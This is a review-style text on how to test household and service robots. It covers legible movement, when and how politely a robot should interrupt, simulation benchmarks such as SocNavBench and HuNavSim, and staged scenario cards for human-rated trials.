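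The formulas also need a list of possible goals, which may not be obvious in a home. The robot could be going to any room, to a person, to its charger or nowhere in particular. Someone meeting it in a hallway may care only whether it will pass on the left or the right, not where it ends up. Yammanuru and colleagues describe work by Bastarache and others that treats the two sides as the goals, so the list is short and covers what that person wants to know.

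When a person and a robot share the steering, the robot has no goal of its own and has to work out where the person wants to go. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) proposes that the robot's movement should show its current guess and the amount of control it takes should show how confident it is. A tester would then need to ask people what they think the robot's guess is and how confident it seems, since a user can correct a wrong guess if the robot signals it clearly.

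### Lights, gaze and speech

Robots can also show where they are going without changing their path. In a 2020 experiment by Hart and others, a robot had fewer conflicts with people walking towards it when it signalled with its gaze than when it used turn-signal lights. Angelopoulos and others reported in 2022 that pointing gestures worked better than gaze. These signals can mislead people. One of Taylor's participants was surprised that the robot waiter would "look at me when it was to go to the other table". When asked how they would make their path clear if they were the server, participants mentioned eye contact or gaze 156 times and speech 11 times.

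A legibility score meant to reflect what residents experience should count such signals. Formulas based on position leave them out, the shortcoming Francis and colleagues identified in standardized metrics generally. Tests in which people guess the robot's goal can easily include them, because participants see and hear the robot as it would behave in the home.

Speech could make the test too easy. If a robot announced "I am going to the bedroom", people would guess its destination nearly perfectly from the first second, however confusing its movement was. The announcement would not help a deaf resident and might interrupt someone's phone call. The tester should run each scenario twice, once with the signals on and once with them off, and report both results. The second result shows how well someone who misses the signals can tell where the robot is going.

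### When exaggeration goes too far

The main objection to legible movement is that exaggeration can itself be odd or intrusive. A person who swung wide across a landing before entering an ordinary door would puzzle onlookers. The comments that Taylor and colleagues collected included 88 that recommended a direct or straight path for clarity and 89 that described sudden changes of direction as hard to understand.

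The legibility formula doesn't limit exaggeration, so in some layouts a robot can keep raising its score by going further and further out of its way. *Generating Legible Motion* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013) therefore limits how inefficient the path can be.

To find that point, they tested seven paths of a moving dot, from the direct one to an extreme detour, and obtained 297 usable responses. Legibility rose with moderate exaggeration and then levelled off. It did not fall significantly even for the extreme path, apparently because many viewers stopped the video early, before the strangest part. The researchers then showed the first half of three of the paths to 90 other people. Viewers of the extreme path were less confident than viewers of the moderate one and more inclined to believe that the dot was heading for neither goal, a kind of confusion that a test can miss if it ends with the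 first guess.

Evidence also suggests that legible movement makes people more comfortable. Dragan (2015), in *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, reports that predictable and legible movement improved performance in a physical task shared with a robot and raised ratings such as trust or comfort. *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) cites separate experiments in which legible movement improved perceived safety, comfort and trust. In an everyday example, people liked the early signal from Shiba's delivery robot, which moved aside eight metres before meeting anyone.

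The objection justifies limiting exaggeration, but not giving up on legibility. The right limit will vary with the person and the place. Newer methods make the amount of exaggeration easier to adjust. *Controlling Intent Expressiveness in Robot Motion with Diffusion Models* (2025), for example, describes models that can generate the same movement with more or less expression. Someone still has to find out from residents how much expression is enough.

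Limiting the cost of the path also does not fully protect other people's space. When Dragan and Srinivasa added an obstacle to one of their simulated scenes, the legible path passed closer to it than the expected path did, because that made the goal clearer. If the obstacle were a resident in an armchair, the robot would crowd that person to make its goal clearer to another resident. A tester who scores legibility should therefore also record the robot's distance from everyone else in the room. A hallway 1.2 metres wide leaves no space to swing out, so the robot would have to show what it is about to do by slowing down early, turning its body or giving a signal.

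## Interruption and politeness

Speech can make a robot's movement easier to read, but it can also interrupt people. Researchers define an interruption as an outside event that breaks someone's concentration on a task at an unpredictable moment. Interruptibility is how receptive a person is to such an event at a given moment. The laundry robot interrupted a phone call to announce that it had finished. *Temporal Models for Robot Classification of Human Interruptibility* (Banerjee and Chernova, 2017) lists reporting that a task is complete as one of the reasons a robot will need to approach people.

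### The cost of an interruption

A tester can measure how disruptive an interruption is by its effect on the person's own task. If the robot speaks to a resident who is on the phone, the tester can time how long she takes to resume her call, count mistakes such as a wrongly noted appointment, and ask her afterwards how annoyed she was. *Robot Classification of Human Interruptibility and a Study of Its Effects* (Banerjee, Silva and Chernova, 2018) lists measures of this kind from earlier research, along with mental workload and the number of tasks people leave unfinished.

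How much an interruption harms performance depends on the task. In the reviewed experiments, people did markedly worse at their work when they had to deal with an on-screen interruption immediately, and the harm was smaller when they could put it off. Researchers found no noticeable harm with physical tasks, perhaps because the work stays in view and people can choose when to pause. A phone call is probably easier to disrupt than folding towels, since the caller keeps talking and the resident has nothing in front of her to show where she left off.

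Interruptions also add up, so an announcement that disrupts little by itself may still be too much for someone who is already interrupted often. The roboticist Laurel Riek and her coauthors studied how robots could help emergency-department staff cope with interruptions, which come as often as once every six minutes and raise the risk of errors that harm patients.

### How a robot estimates interruptibility

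Banerjee and Chernova proposed a scale for robots to use.

| Level | The person's state |
|---|---|
| 4 | Not busy, and aware of the robot |
| 3 | Not busy, but unaware of the robot |
| 2 | Busy, but the robot may interrupt if necessary |
| 1 | Very busy, and the robot should not interrupt |
| 0 | Unknown, because the robot cannot sense enough |

The paper distinguishes interruptibility from the decision to interrupt, which also depends on how urgent the message is. The scale blurs this distinction because levels 1 and 2 include advice about whether to interrupt. A resident in the middle of a difficult call might be at level 1, but the robot should still tell her if the kitchen is on fire.

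The robot uses its sensors to estimate how interruptible a person is from where she is, which way her head and body are turned, where sound is coming from and what objects are near her. In a lounge, someone with a coffee mug seems easier to interrupt than someone with a laptop. Banerjee and colleagues labelled talking on a phone separately from texting, partly because they expected the two to differ in interruptibility.

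To compare methods, the researchers had five people act out everyday activities in a common area while a remotely controlled robot recorded them, producing 1,516 quarter-second segments. One researcher rated every segment on the scale, and two other people each rated about 40 per cent of them. The best method used only the person's position and whether their face was turned towards the robot. It scored 0.94, where 0 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Adding body orientation and sound did not help, and it made some methods much worse because the orientation readings were sometimes wrong by 90 degrees or more.

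A high score here means the robot can reproduce an onlooker's judgement. Hudson, Atkeson and colleagues likewise found in *Predicting Human Interruptibility* that models using simple sensors could estimate interruptibility as well as people do. But onlookers can be wrong about whether someone minds being interrupted, and the people in the recorded scenes were only acting. Good results on recordings also may not carry over to a working robot. When the researchers tried an earlier, nearly perfect model in pilot trials with more varied poses and tasks, it performed noticeably worse, and its output kept changing while the scene stayed almost the same.

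### An experiment with a robot that needs help

In *Effects of Interruptibility-Aware Robot Behavior*, Banerjee, Silva and colleagues (2018) then tested whether better timing makes a difference. Forty-two people aged 21 to 29 built structures from wooden pieces while a robot repeatedly came in to ask for help with its own build. The experimenters also faked technical faults to create breaks, so the robot would sometimes find people with nothing to do.

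The robot approached 14 participants after a random wait, another 14 at a time chosen by a classifier, and the remaining 14 at a time chosen by a hidden person watching through the robot's camera.

| Measure | Random | Classifier | Hidden person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of interruptions in the middle of a build | 41% | 32% | 4% |
| Average wait before approaching a busy person | 17 s | 46 s | 176 s |
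| Average wait before approaching an idle person | 19 s | 10 s | 3 s |
| Median delay before a busy person began to help | 48 s | 21 s | 12 s |
| Median number of requests ignored | 1.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Median rating of the robot's timing and consideration | 4 | 7 | 9 |

Participants completed about the same number of tasks in all three groups, but their ratings suggest that timing mattered, which a test of output alone would have missed. The ratings combine two five-point questions, one on whether the robot chose a good time and one on whether it took the person's workload into account. The reported Kruskal-Wallis H of 21.1, from 41 usable responses, implies that timing accounted for about half of the variation in the ranked ratings. This is a large effect on how people judged the timing, but the questions did not cover the robot's manners in general.

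The delay before helping is weaker evidence, because the difference between the classifier and random timing was not statistically significant at the usual level (p = 0.08). The delay also measures how long the robot waited for help, and the researchers did not measure how long participants took to get back into their own work afterward.

Participants in the experiment also counted as interruptible whenever they were not working on a build, even though half of them used their phones during the breaks. A household robot trained on that definition might treat a resident chatting on the sofa as available.

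Two people took turns as the robot's hidden controller. They had the same instructions but disagreed about the best moment to interrupt. One never interrupted a build. The other liked to approach just as people were finishing and was sometimes early, so about 9 per cent of that controller's interruptions came mid-build. Participants rated the two controllers about equally. Each controller handled only seven participants, which is too few to rule out a difference, but a test probably should not be designed around a single correct moment.

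### The same robot on different wards

People's tolerance for interruptions also depends on where they work. In *Robots in Organizations*, Mutlu and Forlizzi (2008) studied a hospital that used an autonomous delivery robot. They found that staff on the post-partum units, which care for mothers after birth, made the robot part of their work and social life, but staff on the medical units, who had little tolerance for interruptions, resisted it.

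*How do people react to a robot colleague?*, a popular account of the research, describes reactions to TUG, a robot that carried drugs between wards and announced its arrival. One post-natal worker called it "my buddy". Oncology staff found it extremely annoying, and one person lost their temper when it interrupted a phone call. In *A robot as a co-worker?*, Boinot adds that post-natal staff had fewer critical situations and multitasked less, and that a maintenance worker was always there to load the linen.

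The wards differed in more than interruptions. On the medical units, traffic and clutter also got in the robot's way, and staff thought it took more effort than it saved. The study therefore cannot show how much of the resistance came from bad timing. Even so, a certifier who tested the robot only on the post-partum wards would have had no warning of the trouble on the medical units.

Tornbjerg and Kanstrup (2021), in *How socio-technical factors can undermine expectations of human-robot cooperation in hospitals*, found a similar split when they interviewed 26 employees of a Danish hospital. Robots there pulled heavy carts through the basement for the kitchen staff. Porters used the same narrow hallways but did not benefit from the robots, which drove slowly, often in the middle, and stopped whenever something came too close. This was meant to prevent injuries, but it held up everyone behind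 them. Some porters switched the robots off, locked them in rooms or poured food into them.

Homes can have bystanders, as the porters were, such as a teenager whose parents bought the robot. A tester could count how often each household member mutes the robot, switches it off or shuts it out of a room. These counts would give some evidence of annoyance without a questionnaire, although people might also switch a robot off to save power, or put up with an annoying one because someone else needs it.

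According to *14 Robots Were Supposed to Help Nurses. The Experiment Failed*, a healthcare system in Tacoma, Washington, introduced Moxi delivery robots in 2023 and had suspended the programme by 2025. Nurses called the robots "annoying" and complained that they got in the way, though managers also had financial reasons for stopping.

### Three messages during a phone call

Whether a robot should interrupt a resident depends on what it has to tell her as well as how interruptible she is. When she is on the phone, she is equally interruptible whether the laundry is done, a visitor is at the door, or a pan is smoking on the stove, but the smoking pan is more urgent than the laundry.

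A simple rule is to interrupt when waiting would cost more than interrupting:

c × T > K

Here c is the penalty for each minute's delay, T is the number of minutes until she is likely to be free, and K is the penalty for interrupting her now. Suppose K is 5 and the call has ten minutes left. The other penalties below are also made up.

| Message | Cost per minute of delay | Cost of waiting ten minutes | What the robot should do |
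|---|---|---|---|
| The laundry is done | 0.1 | 1 | Wait until she hangs up |
| A visitor is at the door | 1 | 10 | Interrupt briefly, without speaking if possible |
| A pan is smoking | 50 | 500 | Speak at once |

The visitor is the hardest case. The robot could reduce K by showing a message on its screen instead of talking over the caller, or reduce c by telling the visitor that she will be a few minutes. People may reasonably disagree about what to do, as the two hidden controllers did.

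The tester should report two error rates separately: how often the robot delivers a message that could have waited, and how often it delivers an urgent one late or not at all. If the test only counted interruptions, a robot that never spoke would get the best score. Counting correct decisions does not fully solve this. If 90 trials out of 100 involve laundry and ten involve a smoking pan, a silent robot is right 90 per cent of the time. Silence about the smoking pan should be a critical failure, which fails the robot whatever its other scores.

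Urgent messages also need a limit on how long the robot waits to deliver them. In the experiment by Banerjee and colleagues, people gave their highest ratings to the robot with a hidden controller, which waited almost three minutes on average before approaching someone busy. That delay was considerate when the robot needed help with wooden blocks, but it would be dangerous if the robot had to warn someone about a pan on the stove.

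Timing should continue until the resident has understood the warning, because she might not hear it the first time. The test also needs to include some harmless steam from a kettle. Otherwise a robot could pass the test by raising an alarm at everything, and a resident who had heard ten false alarms might ignore the real one.

There is no accepted metric for whether an interruption was justified. Researchers can estimate how busy a person is and measure some of the harm from disturbing her, but someone still has to decide how much each delay matters.

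### Face and the weight of an imposition

Once the robot has decided to interrupt, it can do so politely or rudely. The most influential theory of politeness comes from the linguists Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson, who based it on "face", the public image that people want to keep up. Positive face is the wish to be liked and approved of. Negative face is the wish to act freely, without others getting in the way. Many ordinary acts threaten one or the other, and Brown and Levinson gave a formula for how serious the threat is:

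W = D(S, H) + P(H, S) + R

W is the weight of the act. D is the social distance between the speaker, S, and the hearer, H. P is the power that the hearer has over the speaker, and R is how much of an imposition the act is in their culture. The higher W is, the more speakers soften what they say. They may go from a blunt command to a friendly request, then an apologetic one, then a hint, and if W is high enough, they say nothing.

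Suppose we score each term from 1 to 5, and the robot asks the resident to move a shoe out of its path. They know each other well (D = 1), she can give it orders (P = 4) and the favour is small (R = 1), so W is 6. If it instead asks her to leave her phone call to free a jammed door, R might be 4 and W would be 9, so the robot should ask more carefully or wait.

A request threatens the listener's negative face because it asks her to stop what she is doing. An apology helps repair the damage, but a person who apologizes loses some positive face by admitting a fault. A robot loses nothing by apologizing, so its apology may start to sound empty if it blocks the hallway again the next morning.

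Brown and Levinson were writing mainly about speech, but their theory also fits giving way. A robot that stays in the middle of a hallway restricts the resident's freedom to move, and the imposition is greater if she is carrying something heavy or using a walking frame. The robot protects her negative face by moving aside early. This may help explain why participants in Shiba and colleagues' study rated moving aside early as more polite than slowing down.

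The formula is less useful as a test score. No agreed values exist for a robot's social distance from its owner, or for how much power a visiting child should have over it. Scholars also dispute the idea of face and the influence of the three factors. The formula has no term for urgency, although Brown and Levinson accepted that people speak bluntly in an emergency. A tester who equated politeness with imposing as little as possible would again reward a robot for keeping quiet about the pan.

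### Experiments on polite robots

*Politeness in Human–Robot Interaction* reports eight studies in which a robot arm or a mobile robot took part in setting a table at three levels of politeness. The studies used the linguist Robin Lakoff's rules of politeness, which are not to impose, to give the other person options and to make them feel good. Younger and older adults participated, some live and others by video, and polite behaviour improved their perceptions of the interaction. Testing two robots and two age groups makes this finding more convincing than a single experiment would, but perceptions do not show whether a robot chose the right moment to speak.

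Small changes in wording can affect how people rate a robot. *Gender, more so than Age, Modulates Positive Perceptions of Language-Based Human-Robot Interactions* describes work by Torrey and others in which people viewed a robot giving instructions more favourably when it hedged with words such as "I guess" and "probably". Hedging may suit cooking advice. If the robot hedged when warning someone that a pan was smoking, it might also be rated better, but the warning would be worse.

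Politeness can delay a warning. At 150 words a minute, "A pan is smoking" takes less than two seconds. "I'm so sorry to interrupt, but I thought you might like to know that a pan is smoking" takes about seven, and the pan isn't mentioned until the end.

*Help Me Please* (Srinivasan and Takayama, 2016) examined politeness strategies that robots could use to get help from people. Willingness to help is a sensible outcome to measure for a robot that needs someone to open a door, but it is a poor measure of politeness by itself because people may also help for other reasons. *Robots That Successfully Elicit Help from Humans* cites an experiment by Yamamoto and others in which people responded to a request from a human through a remote dialogue system but ignored a command from a robot.

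Ribino's (2023) systematic review, *The role of politeness in human–machine interactions*, groups research on polite machines mainly by its bearing on trust and acceptance. Both are possible effects of politeness and don't measure it directly, since a resident could trust a robot completely with her laundry and still find it rude.

### Politeness, compliance, deference and likeability

Questionnaires often mix politeness up with other qualities, so that a robot can score well for the wrong reason.

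| Quality | Meaning | How it can differ from politeness |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance | The person does what the robot asks | She opens the door because the robot has asked six times |
| Deference | The robot puts her wishes before its own task or judgement | She told it to be quiet, so it does not mention the pan |
| Likeability | She finds the robot pleasant | She enjoys its jokes, although it keeps interrupting her |

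A robot can be polite without being deferential, although the two are easy to confuse because polite people often give way. A robot sometimes has to refuse, and it can do so courteously. Mott, Williams and colleagues (2024) assessed how robots should respond when people break social or moral norms, for instance by giving an unethical command. People expected the robot to adjust how politely it responded, but did not expect it to copy human politeness strictly. A questionnaire that scored every refusal as rude would therefore fail to measure what people want from a robot in that situation.

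A fairer comparison would keep the message, timing and result the same and change only the robot's manner. The tester could then ask about politeness and liking separately, and record whether the person complied. How people treat the robot also matters. A team that included Victor Kaptelinin and Shikhar Kumar (2024) reported an experiment in which a robot waiter served 24 participants, each seated with another customer played by a researcher. The robot and that customer were each polite or impolite, in every combination. Researchers can therefore test whether a bystander judges the same curt reply differently when the customer was rude first.

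### Robots that speak through language models

Unlike a robot with a fixed script, one that speaks through a large language model may word the same message differently in each trial, so a single courteous reply is little evidence of how it will usually speak. A tester would have to repeat each scenario many times and look at the worst replies as well as the average.

Most of the available evidence comes from text. *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production* (2025) found that human evaluators preferred polite language written by language models to that written by people, even though the models used politeness strategies differently. *Robots with Attitudes* (2025) examines how robots' model-generated personalities influence people's motivation and performance, but not whether people find the robots polite.

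An automatic politeness score can also be badly wrong. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Gohari Sadr and others in which a standard metric rated 84.5 per cent of a model's responses as polite, while only 41.7 per cent were culturally correct. The same review notes that research on politeness with language models has so far covered only language, not gestures or facial expressions. For a robot, it would also leave out volume, distance and whether the robot is blocking someone's way.

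Robot politeness has no accepted metric yet, but a tester can check whether the robot waited for a pause when it could, spoke no louder than necessary, and left when a resident waved it off. People who were in the room would still have to judge whether the robot was polite.

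## Simulation benchmarks for social navigation

Collecting human judgements is slow and expensive, so researchers often test navigation programs on simulated people first. Francis and colleagues define a simulation benchmark as a set of well-defined scenarios, metrics for scoring the results, and a simulator that can both run the robot's program and simulate the pedestrians.

### How a benchmark run works

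*SocNavBench* (Biswas, Wang and colleagues, 2021) is a clear example. A run has six steps:

1. The simulator loads a map and gives the robot a starting point, a goal and a time limit.
2. It adds the people. SocNavBench replays recordings of real pedestrians at their original speed, with an average of 44 people in each episode.
3. The robot's planner, which is the program that chooses its movements, receives everyone's position and sends back a velocity or a new position. The simulator moves the robot and the people forward by a fraction of a second, and the cycle repeats.
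4. The simulator logs every position until the robot reaches the goal, hits a wall or other obstacle, or runs out of time. If the robot hits a person, the simulator logs the collision and the run continues.
5. From this log, software computes metrics such as the length of the path, the jerkiness of the movement, the distance to the nearest person and the time to collision.
6. The software combines the episodes into averages and a success rate. An episode counts as a success only if the robot reached its goal without hitting anyone.

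Biswas and colleagues tested four planners on the same 33 episodes. The one that used the social force model succeeded in 32. ORCA, which looks for a velocity that will avoid collisions, succeeded in 24, and SA-CADRL, which had learned by trial and error, succeeded in 18. A planner that ignored people succeeded in nine, so a robot can get through more than a quarter of the episodes by luck. These results are from 2021 and cover methods that were already established, so they can't be used to rank today's robots.

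### Replayed and reactive people

Other simulators calculate each person's movement during the run. *SEAN 2.0* (Tsoi, Xiang and colleagues, 2022) and *HuNavSim* (Pérez-Higueras, Otero and colleagues, 2023) do this with versions of the social force model. *Demonstrating Arena 5.0* (Shcherbyna, Kästner and colleagues, 2025) presents a simulator that puts HuNavSim's simulated people into photorealistic buildings.

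| Simulator | How people move | Settings | Metrics | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SocNavBench | Replayed recordings, with no reaction to the robot | 33 crowded episodes on large outdoor maps | Success, path, smoothness, distance, time to collision | The social-force planner succeeded most often |
| SEAN 2.0 | Social forces, with varying distances from the robot | Warehouse, laboratory, outdoors | Arrival, collisions, intrusions, time not moving | Robots learned best among people who followed a network of routes and groups |
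| HuNavSim | Social forces, plus six reactions to the robot | Cafeteria, warehouse, house | 28 metrics, including social work | No planner did best on every metric |
| Arena 5.0 | HuNavSim's people | Hospital, office and warehouse, at four levels of difficulty | Similar metrics, plus comparisons with human paths | Averages over 15 runs in each world, published as plots |

SEAN 2.0 also uses simple rules to sort encounters into five situations: crossing someone's path, travelling along the same line as someone, joining a group, leaving a group and having nobody nearby. For example, the robot is crossing someone's path if a person within a set distance is walking roughly at right angles to it. A tester can then see whether a robot that performs well on average does badly in a particular situation, such as joining groups.

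The simulated people in HuNavSim react to the robot in different ways. A "regular" person treats it as another pedestrian, and an "impassive" one as an obstacle. Others stop and stare, approach out of curiosity, keep away in fear, or deliberately block its path. *HuNavSim 2.0* (Escudero-Jiménez, Pérez-Higueras and colleagues, 2025) also lets the simulated people hold conversations and follow one another, and raises the number of metrics to 32.

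Researchers also use simulators to produce material for other tests. *Towards Data-Driven Metrics for Social Robot Navigation Benchmarking* uses human ratings of robot trajectories, some of which come from SocNavGym, where either a person or a trained program steered the robot.

Some of the benchmarks closest to household scale come from research on robots that follow instructions through buildings. According to *LISN* (2025), Habitat 3.0 and HA-VLN add moving, interactive people to photorealistic environments. *HA-VLN 2.0* (2025) covers 90 scenes, 26 kinds of region and 486 human activities, and has a public leaderboard. HabiCrowd uses Habitat to add crowds to 3D reconstructions of indoor spaces, according to *NavIsaacLab* (2026).

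### Fitting the robot to the model

The main weakness of these benchmarks is that neither replayed nor reactive people can reliably stand in for real ones. Replayed people move as real people did, but they don't respond to the robot. Suppose a recording shows the resident walking alone down the middle of her 1.2-metre hallway. She is half a metre wide, which leaves 35 centimetres on either side, and the laundry robot needs 50. If the robot tried to pass her in a replay, it would hit her, whereas the real resident would move over.

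Biswas and colleagues acknowledge this problem. Their scoring assumes that a robot should not make people leave the paths they would have taken without it. They consider this reasonable in a dense crowd, where a robot that cuts across the flow disrupts many people, and in places where everyone else takes priority, such as a hospital with nurses and wheelchair users. But they accept that one person meeting a robot in a supermarket aisle or hospital hallway may reasonably move aside a little, and that their metrics are poorly suited to such encounters. A household robot will meet single people much more often than crowds.

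Simulated people that react to the robot can move aside, but they follow a model that the designer chose. A planner that uses the same model may score well because it predicts their movements unusually accurately, an advantage it would not have with real people.

Pérez-Higueras and colleagues tested their simulator, HuNavSim, by comparing three planners. They ran each planner ten times in a passing scenario and ten times in a crossing scenario. The basic planner only heads for the goal and avoids collisions. The distance planner also tries to keep away from people. The social-force planner, which the researchers developed, uses the social force model to predict where people will go and prefers paths that involve little social work.

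The same model therefore moved the people, guided one of the planners and supplied one of the metrics. The social-force planner had the lowest social work in both scenarios, "as could be expected", in the researchers' words. In the passing scenario it scored 0.98, compared with 1.89 for the distance planner. Yet the distance planner's closest approach to anyone averaged 90 centimetres, while the social-force planner came within 55. A tester's choice of planner would therefore depend on the metric, and neither metric shows which planner people would prefer. From their tests, Pérez-Higueras and colleagues claim only that HuNavSim is useful for comparing planners "under the given model".

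ORCA's results show how much the choice of simulated people can matter. In theory, ORCA avoids every collision if everyone in the scene also uses it. With SocNavBench's replayed pedestrians, who did nothing to avoid the robot, ORCA hit people in eight of the 33 episodes, even though Biswas and colleagues had adjusted it to do all the avoiding itself.

ORCA and SA-CADRL kept similar distances from others in SocNavBench, but in earlier tests by SA-CADRL's developers, where everyone in a scene used the same method, SA-CADRL passed closer to others than ORCA did. The earlier tests had only two or four moving figures, so crowding may explain some of the difference between the results. Neither set of tests shows how close the robots would have come to real people, some of whom would have stepped aside.

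Designers have tried to make reactive simulated people behave less uniformly. Escudero-Jiménez and colleagues let users randomly vary the strength of the social forces so that people respond differently. This makes it harder for a planner to exploit one exact pattern of behavior, but the people all still follow the same basic model. *SocRATES* (2024) uses a language model to write instructions for each simulated person and adds gestures between people and the robot. However, the language model could be wrong about what people would do.

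A tester could run the same robot among pedestrians replayed from recordings and among several kinds of simulated pedestrians that react to it. If the robot did well with all of them, its score would be less likely to depend on how one model simulates pedestrians. The tester would have good reason to distrust the result if the robot did well only with pedestrians driven by a social-force model.

### Testing dangerous behaviour safely

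Simulation is still useful despite these problems, because some tests would be unethical with real people, such as checking whether a robot brakes for a toddler. Pérez-Higueras and colleagues note that human participants may be at risk early in a robot's development, when its behaviour is least reliable. For the same reason, *Towards Data-Driven Metrics for Social Robot Navigation Benchmarking* treats simulation as the only acceptable source of dangerous trajectories. Of the 4,427 trajectories in its original collection, 4,245 came from simulators.

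Simulation is also repeatable, so two robots can face exactly the same crowd, which is nearly impossible in a public place. Researchers can ask volunteers to repeat a set route in a laboratory, but Biswas and colleagues warn that such instructions can make people walk unnaturally. They recommend simulation as a cheaper first stage for choosing planners and settings, but still consider real-world tests necessary.

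A certifier can reject a robot that drives into a simulated person who has been standing in plain view, even if the simulator's model of human behaviour is imperfect. A collision is harder to interpret if a real person would have stepped aside. Good scores also require more caution, because a simulator can leave out difficulties that the robot would face in a home.

One such difficulty is detecting people. In its default mode, SocNavBench gives the planner the position of every pedestrian in the scene, so the planner would have the position of a resident behind a blind corner before she came into view. SocNavBench can supply simulated camera images instead, but Biswas and colleagues did not use them in their comparison.

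By default, SocNavBench waits for the planner before moving the people, so the robot always has enough time to plan. ORCA spent an average of 49 seconds planning for journeys that lasted 22 seconds in the simulation, and the other three planners also took longer to plan than to travel. A faster computer would reduce the planning time, and much of ORCA's came from an additional program for getting around obstacles. Still, a robot that planned this slowly in a real hallway would have to stop repeatedly or act on out-of-date information. *LISN* makes a similar criticism of Habitat 3.0 and other simulators in which the robot and the people take turns.

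Researchers need comparable tests with real robots and people to learn whether simulated rankings hold outside simulation. According to *RESONATE* (2026), the field had lacked an extensive real-world benchmark that compared several social navigation methods on the same robot, with repeated trials and precise tracking. *RESONATE* tests eight controllers in this way, and participants rate each run.

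Some of RESONATE's controllers resemble the three planners in HuNavSim's tests. They include a planner that considers only obstacles, one that adds a penalty for being near people and one that adds a penalty for social work. Researchers could run the same controllers in both settings to check whether the simulator ranked them in the same order as the people who met the robot. Without such a comparison, a certifier should treat a simulated ranking as a prediction.

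### A robot that stands still

Suppose the laundry robot detects people ahead, stops on the landing and stays there until the test ends. It avoids entering anyone's personal space but fails to deliver the laundry. Roboticists call a version of this the freezing robot problem, in which a robot predicts that people will block every path and stops moving.

SocNavBench would record a timeout for a robot that never moved, giving it a success rate of zero. Its other metrics are less helpful in this case because Biswas and colleagues computed most of them only on the 29 episodes that all four planners completed. This made the averages comparable but excluded the episodes in which any planner got stuck. If one of the planners had never moved, no episodes would have been left to compare. A motionless robot might also have collisions, because replayed pedestrians would walk into it.

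HuNavSim and SEAN 2.0 record whether the robot arrived and how long it stood still. But HuNavSim lets users choose which metrics to compute, so a robot that never moved could get a perfect score if the user selected only intrusions. Arena 5.0 also logs idle time, but Shcherbyna and colleagues define its success rate as the share of runs with fewer than two collisions. Taken literally, this definition would count a run as a success even if the robot never moved, or if it hit someone once.

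Averaging the metrics can rank a motionless robot above one that reaches its destination. Suppose a tester scores ten qualities from 0 to 1, including arrival. The motionless robot gets 0 for arrival and 1 for everything else, an average of 0.9. A robot that gets 1 for arrival and averages 0.85 on the other nine qualities gets 0.865. The tester could require arrival before considering the other scores, but a robot could still meet that requirement by standing still until the last moment it could leave and arrive in time.

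Sometimes a robot should stand still. In HuNavSim's passing scenario, the robot using the social-force planner stopped for an average of 1.8 seconds, probably to give way. It took about 36 seconds to arrive, compared with 26 for the basic planner. In the resident's hallway, it would be considerate to wait in a doorway but not in the middle of the hallway. A useful score would therefore have to include where the robot stopped and whether anyone could get past.

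Averages can hide other trade-offs too. These are the shares of time that the three planners spent in people's intimate and personal space in HuNavSim's crossing scenario:

| Planner | Intimate space | Personal space | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 13.7% | 28.5% | 42.2% |
| Distance | 14.6% | 25.2% | 39.8% |
| Social-force | 1.6% | 44.9% | 46.5% |

The social-force planner ranks worst on the total, although it almost entirely avoided intimate space. If only intimate space counted, it would rank first by a wide margin. *Towards Data-Driven Metrics for Social Robot Navigation Benchmarking* criticizes researchers for often making claims without considering such trade-offs. One planner is clearly better than another only if it does at least as well on every relevant metric and better on at least one, so many comparisons have no clear winner.

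An intrusion score also doesn't show who caused the intrusion. HuNavSim's "threatening" person walks up to the robot and blocks its way. All three planners spent 45 to 58 per cent of the time in that person's intimate space. The social-force planner had the highest figure, even though it spent more time almost fully stopped. Pérez-Higueras and colleagues attribute the stopping to avoiding disturbance and possible collisions. A household robot could get a similarly bad score for stopping safely when a child ran up to it. HuNavSim separates collisions that the robot causes from those that a person causes, and a tester should do the same for intrusions.

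### Home life

Most of these benchmarks simulate people walking through public places or workplaces. The benchmark in *SocialNav* (2025) has nine large scenes (three parks, three roads, two offices and a campus) with digital people added at random. *Scenario Generation for Social Navigation* describes current benchmarks as focusing mainly on distance metrics in random, dense crowds. HuNavSim includes a house, but someone still has to add the things that people do there.

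A resident in an armchair may be unable to move aside quickly, and if the simulator represents her as a small circle, a path can look clear when her outstretched legs block it. The social force model describes walking pedestrians, so it is of little use for predicting how she would respond. SEAN 2.0 includes stationary people, but as members of conversational groups.

Arena 5.0 partly addresses the inclusion of children. It can generate unexpected scenes, such as children in a warehouse, and people who run towards the robot, play with it or get in its way. These scenes could show whether a robot stops in time. They would be less useful for testing whether it frightens a child, because the simulated child's reaction depends on how the designer has programmed it.

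SEAN 2.0's five situations and the three scenarios in HuNavSim's tests include no pets or closed doors. A dog asleep in a doorway may not move for a robot, and a robot that keeps trying to get past may wake or frighten it. A closed bedroom door can mean someone wants privacy. In a test that scores only collisions, distance and arrival, a robot delivering laundry to that bedroom would score higher by opening the door and taking the basket in than by leaving it outside.

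Simulation benchmarks also mostly leave out speech. In HuNavSim 2.0, simulated people can talk to one another, and one person's speech can prompt another to follow. But none of the 28 metrics in the original HuNavSim measures sound, so the laundry robot would get the same scores whether it stayed quiet or interrupted the resident's phone call.

A tester could build some of these scenes with existing tools. HuNavSim's "curious" person, for example, stops what they were doing, approaches the robot and loses interest after 30 seconds. Making that person smaller and faster would produce something like a toddler. The tester would still need to observe real toddlers around robots to know whether 30 seconds is realistic and whether a toddler would grab the laundry.

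## Staged scenarios rated by people

Real people react to a robot in ways that simulated pedestrians may not, but their reactions vary from one encounter to the next. Researchers limit this variation by staging a scenario, a specified encounter that they can repeat with different robots or control programs. Participants or observers then rate the robot's behaviour.

### Specifying a scenario

Francis and colleagues suggest writing each scenario on a card with standard headings. Their example is a head-on meeting, which they call "Frontal Approach".

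| Heading | Entry |
|---|---|
| Setting | A space wide enough for the robot and the person to pass each other |
| Robot's task | Cross from one side to the other |
| Intended human behaviour | Cross in the opposite direction |
| Success | The robot arrives and hits nobody |
| Qualities to judge | Comfort, legibility and politeness |
| Ideal outcome | The robot gets around the person in a socially acceptable way |
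| Failures | The robot hits the person or runs out of time |

Under the card's criteria, an encounter counts only if the robot and the person face each other, are moving towards each other at the start, and have room to pass. A tester can add a "human behavior playbook", which tells participants how to act and can include variations, such as a person in a hurry. The robot's role matters too, because people may expect more deference from a servant than from a fellow pedestrian.

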